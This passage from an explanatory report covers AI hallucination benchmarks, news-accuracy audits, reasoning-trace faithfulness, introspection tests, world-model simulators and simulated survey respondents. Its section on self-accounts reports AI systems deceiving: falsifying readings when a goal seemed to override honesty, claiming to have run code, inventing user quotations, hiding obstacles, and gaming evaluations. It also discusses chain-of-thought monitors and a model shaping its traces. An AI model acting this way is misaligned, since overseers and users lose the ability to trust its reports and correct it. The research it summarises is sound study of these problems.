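| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave almost as few wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro, but it did so by abstaining on a third of the questions. For someone who already has an answer, the last column is more relevant, and there Claude Opus 4.5 is much closer to GPT-5 than to Gemini. Newer models have come out, and the researchers did not design the test as a controlled comparison between companies.

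They also tried a simple remedy in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Correct answers also fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. The remedy also needs at least three runs of the model for every question, which supports Xing's point about cost.

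Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but they still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

A model can lower its error rate by abstaining, but abstaining can also make it less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities and checks the responses against reference descriptions. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both matched the reference 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, because Llama abstained more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which makes a model much less useful if it could have answered some of them correctly.

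*Know2Guess* (2026) measures this in small, open models by including both questions a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question that called for it, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained too rarely, on only 11% of the questions that called for it, and it answered 41% of the others correctly. Qwen3.5-9B had the best overall score. It abstained on 92% of the questions that called for it and only 6% of those it should have answered, but it answered just 48% of the latter correctly.

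*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models without search, and its main score ranks a wrong guess below an abstention. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the benchmark has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering, and a language model generated the questions from authoritative sources. Models are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so each model has to use its own threshold for when to answer. One question is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. A model could fail most questions like this and still be reliable on what people usually ask.

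A well-calibrated model can still make many errors, so they need to be counted separately. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time.

### Audits of chatbots on news and false claims

Benchmarks like these usually test a model by itself on questions with short, settled answers, while audits test the products people use, often with search, on subjects where the facts may still be changing.

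In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, published results for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about politics, health, foreign affairs and other news topics. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, almost 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok had the highest rate, at nearly 52%. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times.

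Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, says AI developers "are essentially grading their own homework". Forum AI is independent of those developers, but the error rates it reported still depend on how accurately its model grades the answers. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

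Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors. If so, polish would be evidence against an answer's accuracy (a likelihood ratio below 1). This may be because polished answers tend to be longer and make more claims that could be wrong.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots in August about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects such as wars and quarrels in the royal family. Multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles on the claims. Publishing a correction evidently does not guarantee that a chatbot will find and use it.

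Two days later, Huo (2026) reported a more favourable result in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

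### Why the results differ

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. A chatbot handles a question about a propaganda story correctly if it rejects the story, and fact-checkers may already have written about the best-known ones. If every story in a test is false, a chatbot would also do well by rejecting every claim it didn't recognise. A question about an election may instead require several correct names, dates and rules.

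Error rates also vary with the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about scientific topics with a broad consensus. We would expect something similar from the theorem, because texts repeat well-established facts many times.

An event that happened after a model was trained doesn't appear in its training text, so the model can only decline to answer, guess or rely on a web search. For a breaking story, a search may find little, and some of what it finds may repeat the false claim the user is asking about.

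Search can therefore replace errors of memory with errors in choosing sources. A model without search won't cite RT, but it also can't report yesterday's election result. NPR's finding on search summaries suggests that how a product selects and uses search results matters, not just whether it has them. Readers can separately check whether the cited pages support what a chatbot writes.

The definition of an error can change the figures more than anything else. Forum AI's headline result was that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Counting only factual errors reduces the figure to 36%, which is still a rate per answer rather than per claim. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 96% chance of being true, about 34% of answers will contain at least one error. SimpleQA asks for a single fact per question, so its error rates cannot be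 compared directly with Forum AI's.

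## Models' accounts of their own reasoning and actions

A reader can check a chatbot's claim about an election against the official results, but it is harder to check what the chatbot says about itself, such as why it recommended a drug or whether it tested a program it wrote. These accounts matter more now that people use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and then report back. Someone who gives an agent a day's work usually reads the report, not the hundreds of steps behind it.

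Models give three kinds of account of themselves:

| Account | What would make it true | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning trace, the working a model writes before it answers | The considerations in it led to the answer, and it omits none that mattered | A repeat of the question with one consideration changed; measurements of the model's internal computation |
| An answer to "why did you do that?" | The stated reason caused the action | The trace from the time; a repeat in which the stated reason is absent but the action stays the same |
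| A statement of what was done, such as "I ran the tests" | The event happened as described | A log of the commands that the software carried out |

A log can show whether a model ran tests, because running them is an event outside the model, but no comparable record shows why the model gave an answer. Developers can store every number in the model's calculation, but researchers can interpret only some of them. Researchers mostly test claims about a model's reasons by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes.

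A trace can contain correct reasoning about a problem but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might copy an answer from a leaked answer key and then write a valid proof that played no part in getting the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately represents what led to the answer. The small text-only model that topped the chest X-ray benchmark gave unfaithful explanations, since they described images it had never received.

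### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the tester knows about. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the trace acknowledges this:

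faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that the trace attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changes their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning traces mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

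These rates determine how much we can infer when a reasoning trace omits a hint. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint changed the model's answer, and the model never acknowledges a hint that had no effect. If it acknowledges 25% of the hints that do change its answers, an omission lowers the probability that the hint changed the answer only to 43%. If it acknowledges 90% of them, the probability falls to 9%.

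Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers publish their parameters, with 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

Two automatic methods of judging the traces gave different results:

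| Hint | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by keyword search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes it | 54% | 97% |
| It appears in a hidden answer key | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects it | 78% | 81% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79% | 88% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for C on other grounds would pass the keyword search but could fail Claude Sonnet 4's check, because it doesn't acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

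DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. This does not show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Young's rates may also be slightly too low, because each model answered only once without a hint and once with each hint. An unsure model could have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case a trace that did not credit the hint would have been accurate.

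Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned it, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a model that only names an option has no reason to mention the hint.

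Newer models are not always more faithful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports slightly more unfaithful reasoning in them than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

### Working or explanation

Some researchers argue that reasoning traces are useful evidence because a model can't do hard tasks without them. A model performs a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can solve a long problem only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input. Others suspect that a model often reaches an answer first and then writes reasoning to fit it.

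*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the first view. The researchers had a language model rate traces on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Leading models scored well on both measures on difficult benchmarks. But a good explanation written to fit the answer would also score well, so the scores show that the traces were complete as arguments, not that the models relied on them.

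Stronger support comes from tests of whether traces help to catch misbehaviour. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI researchers that used 13 such evaluations. The researchers scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Monitors that read the traces did much better in nearly all settings than those given only the model's actions, and longer traces were generally more informative.

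Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives an example of a trace revealing reasoning that the user would not have learned from the final report. In a test that gave GPT-5 an incentive to falsify readings, the model acted deceptively in 3% of runs when its instructions set a weak goal and in 21% when they set a strong one. With the strong goal, its traces typically contained an explicit argument that the goal overrode its usual honesty.

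Evidence for the other view comes from ordinary questions as well as planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the change of argument suggests that the model was justifying an answer it was already likely to give. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

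Young also cites experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. If an answer changed, the model was relying on what it had written. The effect varied substantially from task to task, which suggests that each view is right about some tasks.

Reasoning traces are probably least reliable in hint tests. A model can copy a hinted letter without working anything out, so it need not mention the hint, but it could hardly do a long calculation without writing it down. Young reports that Baker and colleagues argue a trace can help a monitor without recording the whole computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters. A trace that describes a forbidden shortcut is therefore strong evidence that the model at least considered it, but the lack of such a description is much weaker evidence that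 the model took no shortcut, especially a simple one.

Reasoning traces may also become less informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 can control what its trace contains more reliably than almost all earlier Anthropic models, and treats this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

### Asking about a state that researchers induced

A model would need some access to its internal states, or a record of them, to accurately answer "why did you do that?" Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by inducing states with known content. Lindsey asked Claude models to talk about a word such as "bread" and recorded their activations, the numbers passing through the network. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented bread.

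Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern for a word to the model's activations as it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word, and then identify it. Otherwise, it could have inferred the thought from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and location. With no injection, none of the released models reported an injection in any of 100 trials. In this experiment, a "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was weak evidence that there was none. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

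Another of Lindsey's experiments tested more directly how a model explains its actions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. That answer depended on the model's internal state, but it was false because the model hadn't written the word.

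Later studies found that the success rate depends heavily on training and prompting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3, then removed the internal pattern behind its refusals because training might have taught the model to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

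| Model and condition | Reports an injection that took place | Reports an injection that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, with the right word | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.3% | not stated |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points more than without it |

The Gemma figures count any report of an injection. The model both reported an injection and named the right concept in only 4.6% of trials before the change and 24.1% after it. Both models could evidently detect more than they reported by default, so a model's denial may reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

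Detecting that something is odd is easier than identifying it or its source. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged but stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected injections much as Claude did, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they could answer that the prompt was the cause, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The researchers conclude that these models may be detecting anomalies in general rather than examining their own states. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

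In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered part of the computation in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether anything had changed. The models showed no ability to detect the changes. Their reports ranked an altered run above an unaltered one with probability 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet a simple classifier that read the same activations identified altered runs with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another, so the information was inside the models but did not reach their answers. These models were much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, and Ferrara's alterations included more than injected concepts, so the result does not contradict Lindsey's.

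Even the successes do not show that a model can explain its decisions, because naming one strong, artificially induced concept is simpler than identifying which of many considerations led to an action. Lindsey also cautions that the models embellished their reports with details the experiment could not verify, such as how the thought felt.

### Reports of work that was not done

In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged these claims, the model made up more details to defend them, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because the model's earlier reasoning had been removed from its input. When asked how it had reached an earlier answer, the model would have had no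 record of its reasoning and could only have given a plausible account.

Similar claims appear in later system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a model. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model updating a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour from training and testing. Colliander (2026) reports in *Avslöjandet* that these included invented figures and hidden mistakes.

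Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than the company's earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. But while monitoring internal use, Anthropic found a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user. In another case, the model had to count consecutive alerts that nobody had answered. It claimed that a user had praised it, made up the user's name, and reset the count. The conversation log shows that both claims were false. Such cases were very rare, but Anthropic's figures cover only what its automated monitoring caught.

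A report can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Every sentence in such a report might be true, so a reader would have to compare the report with a log of the whole task to find what was left out.

OpenAI has also tried training a version of GPT-5 to confess when it breaks rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results from five tests for hallucination. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. In 11% it confessed to a hallucination that had not occurred, and in 42.2% it neither hallucinated nor confessed. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, and about 6% of the answers without a confession contained a hallucination.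 But a model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise, and the 6% figure would be higher on tasks where the model hallucinates more often.

Even an accurate log may not show that an agent did what the user wanted, because an agent that games a test can truthfully report that its program passed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan tested how often models get a high score without completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would learn more by trying an agent's program on cases the agent had not seen.

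## What a simulated environment can show about the real world

A world model is an AI system that predicts or generates how an environment changes in response to actions. For example, a user can push a ball across a room generated by a world model and watch where it rolls. If an engineer uses that room to prepare a robot for a real room, it matters whether a real ball would roll the same way.

### Learned simulators and written ones

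Google DeepMind announced the world model Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. A user supplies a description or picture, then moves through the resulting scene with the keyboard. The system builds the scene frame by frame as the user explores, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). The user can also type commands to change the weather or add characters while the scene is running.

A conventional simulator instead follows equations a programmer wrote. To drop a ball, it repeats two calculations: it increases the ball's speed by 9.8 metres per second for each second that passes, then uses that speed to work out how far the ball falls before the next step. To move the experiment to the Moon, the programmer changes 9.8 to 1.6. Genie has no such setting. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that the model itself simulates effects such as spilled water, with no game engine running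 in the background. Whatever it has learned about gravity comes from examples and is spread across its parameters.

Simulators that learn from examples have practical advantages over conventional ones. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, point out that a conventional simulator needs a digital version of every object and handles soft objects and people poorly. Making its images look real can take months. A video model can generate realistic scenes, including soft objects and people, from a picture and a prompt.

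DeepMind claims Genie 4 accurately simulates collisions and aerodynamics, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. But kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* reports that it doesn't always reproduce complex physical interactions accurately, and that objects can change their appearance or position as a session goes on. A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, and news reports describe this as double Genie 3's limit. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025) had put that model's limit at "a few minutes", although the public prototype limited users to 60 seconds, according to Google's *Project Genie*.

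These limits matter more outside entertainment. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which Genie 4 simulated the steps of robot tasks to rehearse them before real trials. It also reports, citing Wikipedia, that the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 to build a driving simulator.

### Verification and validation

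People who build simulations distinguish two kinds of error. Verification means checking whether the program correctly computes the model its designers intended, and validation means checking whether that model matches, closely enough for its purpose, the part of the world it is meant to represent.

Suppose a program simulates a drop from 20 metres. Without air resistance, the fall takes 2.02 seconds. A program that updates the speed and position only every half second can give about 1.8 seconds instead. This is a failure of verification, and smaller time steps will fix it. If the falling object is a feather, even a precisely computed 2.02 seconds is wrong, because the equations leave out the air. Detecting this second error, a failure of validation, requires knowledge of how real feathers fall.

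The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues in *Computer Simulations in Science*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, that scientists can rarely do the two checks separately. They often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and then judge the equations and the computing methods together by the results.

Verification is even less useful for a learned world model. Engineers can check that the software runs the network correctly, but nobody wrote down a theory of falling objects for the network to compute. There is also independent evidence for a conventional simulator's equations, since physicists have tested the law of gravity in many other settings. For a learned simulator, nearly all the evidence of accuracy has to come from comparing its predictions with the real world.

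### Physical accuracy in generated video

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, using the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each video model received a single frame or up to three seconds of film from the opening and generated the next five seconds. Most models also received a written description of the scene.

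The researchers compared each generated video with the real one using four measures. The simplest concerns where things move:

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in at least one

The other measures cover when movement happens, how much there is and how closely the pixels match. Repeats of a real experiment also vary, so the researchers filmed each one twice. The movement in the two takes overlapped by 0.68 on average, and the scoring treats the match between them as 100%. The best model, VideoPoet, had an overlap of 0.20 and an overall score of 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0.

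Sora's videos nevertheless looked the most real. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos, it identified the generated one in 55.6% of cases for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and in 86.9% for Lumiere, which scored 23.0 on physics. Across the eight models, the researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but Sora's results show that a model can do well on realism and badly on Physics-IQ.

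A video can look real and still be physically wrong. Its frames look real if their textures, light and shapes resemble those in photographs, but physical accuracy depends on how one frame follows from another. In one test of Runway Gen 3, a burning match was about to enter a glass of water. The model generated sharp, realistic frames in which a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

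Training on ordinary film also biases a model towards what is common. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green. Similarly, a model trained mostly on videos of whole lines of dominoes falling might show the dominoes behind the duck falling too. The video would look natural to a viewer who hadn't seen the real experiment.

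### What the physics scores measure

Sora's low score came partly from bad physics and partly from its videos often cutting to a different shot, against instructions, which the scoring penalises heavily. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found problems with more than half of its 198 test videos. Some descriptions left out information that even a person would need, such as how fast a tennis ball was moving before it hit a duck. Some of the real videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment, and models lost points for failing to predict it.

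The researchers rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring so that every video counted equally. Six newer models then scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video). These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, but the researchers also ran the original test. Wan 2.2 scored 35.4 on it, still far from 100 but higher than the 22.8 scored in 2025 by the best model that started from a single image.

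The results for Sora 2 show that the score can depend on more than a model's grasp of physics. In October 2025 it scored 40.6 in a single run with the original descriptions and the revised scoring. In April 2026 it averaged 15.7 over four runs under the same conditions. Rewriting the descriptions raised this to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. The new wording can hardly have improved the model's grasp of physics, so part of the original gap reflected how well it followed instructions. The drop since October also shows that a test result may not hold for a later version of a product with the same name.

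Comparing a generated video with a recording can also penalize a model for a physically possible outcome. A falling stack of blocks, for example, can land in several ways, but the recording shows only one. *Principia* (2026) instead checks whether the events within each generated video are consistent with one another, as physical laws require. It too finds that current generators produce realistic textures but physically inconsistent events.

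A person with many videos to check might ask another AI system to look for physical errors, but *Principia* also reports that most models that accept images and text did little better than guessing. The best was right 67% of the time. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of questions about physics.

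### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Even if a model's videos matched the recordings every time, the model might not have learned the laws behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate predictions show that a model has learned the underlying law, using planetary motion, where the law is known.

Researchers simulated planets orbiting their suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999).

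Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers trained the model further on examples of this force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted the model's own force predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance and the second mass play no part. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

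A model could predict so well without the law by learning only the shape of orbits. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. Someone who knows only the shape can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and use it to predict the planet's path, without knowing anything about force.

The difference would matter under new conditions. If a second star passed through the solar system, the planets would leave their ellipses, and a forecast that continued the old curves would fail. Newton's law would still apply, with an extra term for the new star. Vafa and colleagues didn't run this test, but they showed that the model failed to apply the law to a new kind of question, which makes failure under new conditions likely. The unseen solar systems came from the same simulation as the training data, so they were new only in a weak sense.

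*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the failure can be avoided. Vafa's model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

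Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough if the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The current and previous positions give the velocity, and the planet's distance from the sun gives the acceleration. When the model could use only two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well (R² of about 0.9).

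The model that fitted ellipses forecast better over long ranges because using many past positions helps average out noise. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on familiar orbits would pick the one that relied less on force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to cope with radically new conditions. They looked for force inside the model, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how their model extended what it had learned. Finding a quantity in a network's activations does not prove that the network uses it to make predictions.

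### Testing robots in a generated world

A simulator can get much of the physics wrong and still help someone choose between options. Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with policies, which are programs that take in camera images and an instruction and decide how a two-armed robot should move its arms.

The team fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on recordings of robots so that it could generate what four cameras would see from an image of a scene and a series of planned arm positions. The policy then chose its next movements based on the generated images, Veo generated the result, and the cycle repeated for eight seconds. People watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

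The researchers compared eight versions of the policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 trials with real robots. In familiar kinds of scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

They also tested changes the robot had not met in training. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then recreated the scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these kinds of change was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would lower the success rate the most and extra toys the least. However, a correlation over so few conditions is imprecise, and the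 team was testing its own system.

The predicted success rates were consistently too low. A high correlation allows this, as an invented example shows:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The correlation here is 1, and anyone choosing a policy would correctly pick A. But someone who needed a robot that works at least 70% of the time would wrongly reject A. A user can correct for a known error, as with the thermometer that reads too high, but needs real-world trials to find out what the error is.

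Other failures are harder to correct. Veo had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else. The simulator was also less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all of them succeeded so rarely that their results were hard to distinguish. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, so the results don't cover tasks such as clearing a table, where an early mistake can cause a later one.

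The team also searched for dangerous behaviour, which would be risky to provoke in reality. In one generated scene, a robot instructed to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way. A simulated accident is useful even if the simulator is often wrong, because engineers can check it in a controlled trial. A simulation without accidents is much weaker evidence of safety, because the simulator may misrepresent the contact that would cause one. A policy might also behave differently if it could detect that it was in a simulation.

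### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also simulate people by asking a language model to answer survey questions as a particular person or group would. This is cheaper and faster than a survey, but its accuracy for a group can differ greatly from its accuracy for the group's individual members. Suppose that 60% of a town's residents support a new road. A program that assigns "yes" to a random 60% of them gets the town's average exactly right. It gets each resident right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because its answers don't depend on who the resident is.

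Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of accuracy in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts and had it answer questions as each person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model gave the person's own answer about 69% of the time. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer as before about 81% of the time. The study's headline figure of 85% is the ratio of these two rates, so it doesn't mean 85% of the simulated answers were correct.

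To compare averages, the researchers repeated five published experiments with both the participants and their simulated versions. The effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, which is a very close match, although it rests on only five experiments. A researcher could reasonably use such a simulation to narrow down which messages to test on real people. It would be a poor guide to what a particular person thinks, since nearly a third of the individual answers were wrong.

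These results also depended on long interviews with the people being simulated. They are weak evidence of how well a model could simulate someone from only their age and occupation, or predict their opinions on an event that happened after the interview.

### Conditions for relying on a simulation

A simulation is a reasonable guide to action when someone has validated it on the quantity the decision depends on, under the conditions where it will be used, and with an error small enough for the purpose. Suppose a warehouse wants a robot that drops fewer than one parcel in 100. Evidence that a simulator ranks robots correctly helps the warehouse choose which to try first, but it doesn't establish any robot's drop rate. To learn that from the simulator, the warehouse would need to know how simulated drop rates compare with real ones for parcels like its own.

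The range in which a simulator is reliable is harder to judge if the simulator is learned than if it is based on equations. A physicist can often say when an equation stops applying, such as when air resistance becomes too large to ignore. A video model will generate an equally smooth video of a parcel heavier than any in its training data, so the video doesn't show that the model is outside its range. The warehouse would therefore have to include heavy parcels in its real trials, and repeat some trials whenever the developer updated the simulator.

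Claims about rare failures take the most trials to validate. A robot that drops one parcel in 100 has about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row without a drop, so 300 perfect real trials would only just support the claim that a robot drops fewer than one in 100. A simulator can run millions of trials, but they would reduce uncertainty about the real robot only if simulated drops matched real ones.

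## How an AI system could tell a real environment from a simulated one

An engineer who tests a warehouse robot knows which trials took place in a simulator and which in the warehouse. The program that controls the robot receives only camera images, which could have come from either. AI agents that work on computer networks have the same problem, because developers test them on simulated networks before customers use them on real ones. In 2026 several agents treated real organisations' systems as parts of a test and broke into them.

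Philosophers have long discussed an extreme version of this problem, in which the whole world might be an imitation. The AI agent's version lacks most of what makes theirs hard to answer.

### The sceptical argument and its critics

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes imagined a powerful demon that gave him false experiences of a world. Modern versions replace the demon with a computer. The argument has two premises:

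1. I cannot rule out that I am in a perfect simulation.
2. If I cannot rule that out, I do not know ordinary facts, such as the fact that I have hands.

If nobody can rule out that I am in a simulation, then I do not know I have hands, even if a simulation is unlikely.

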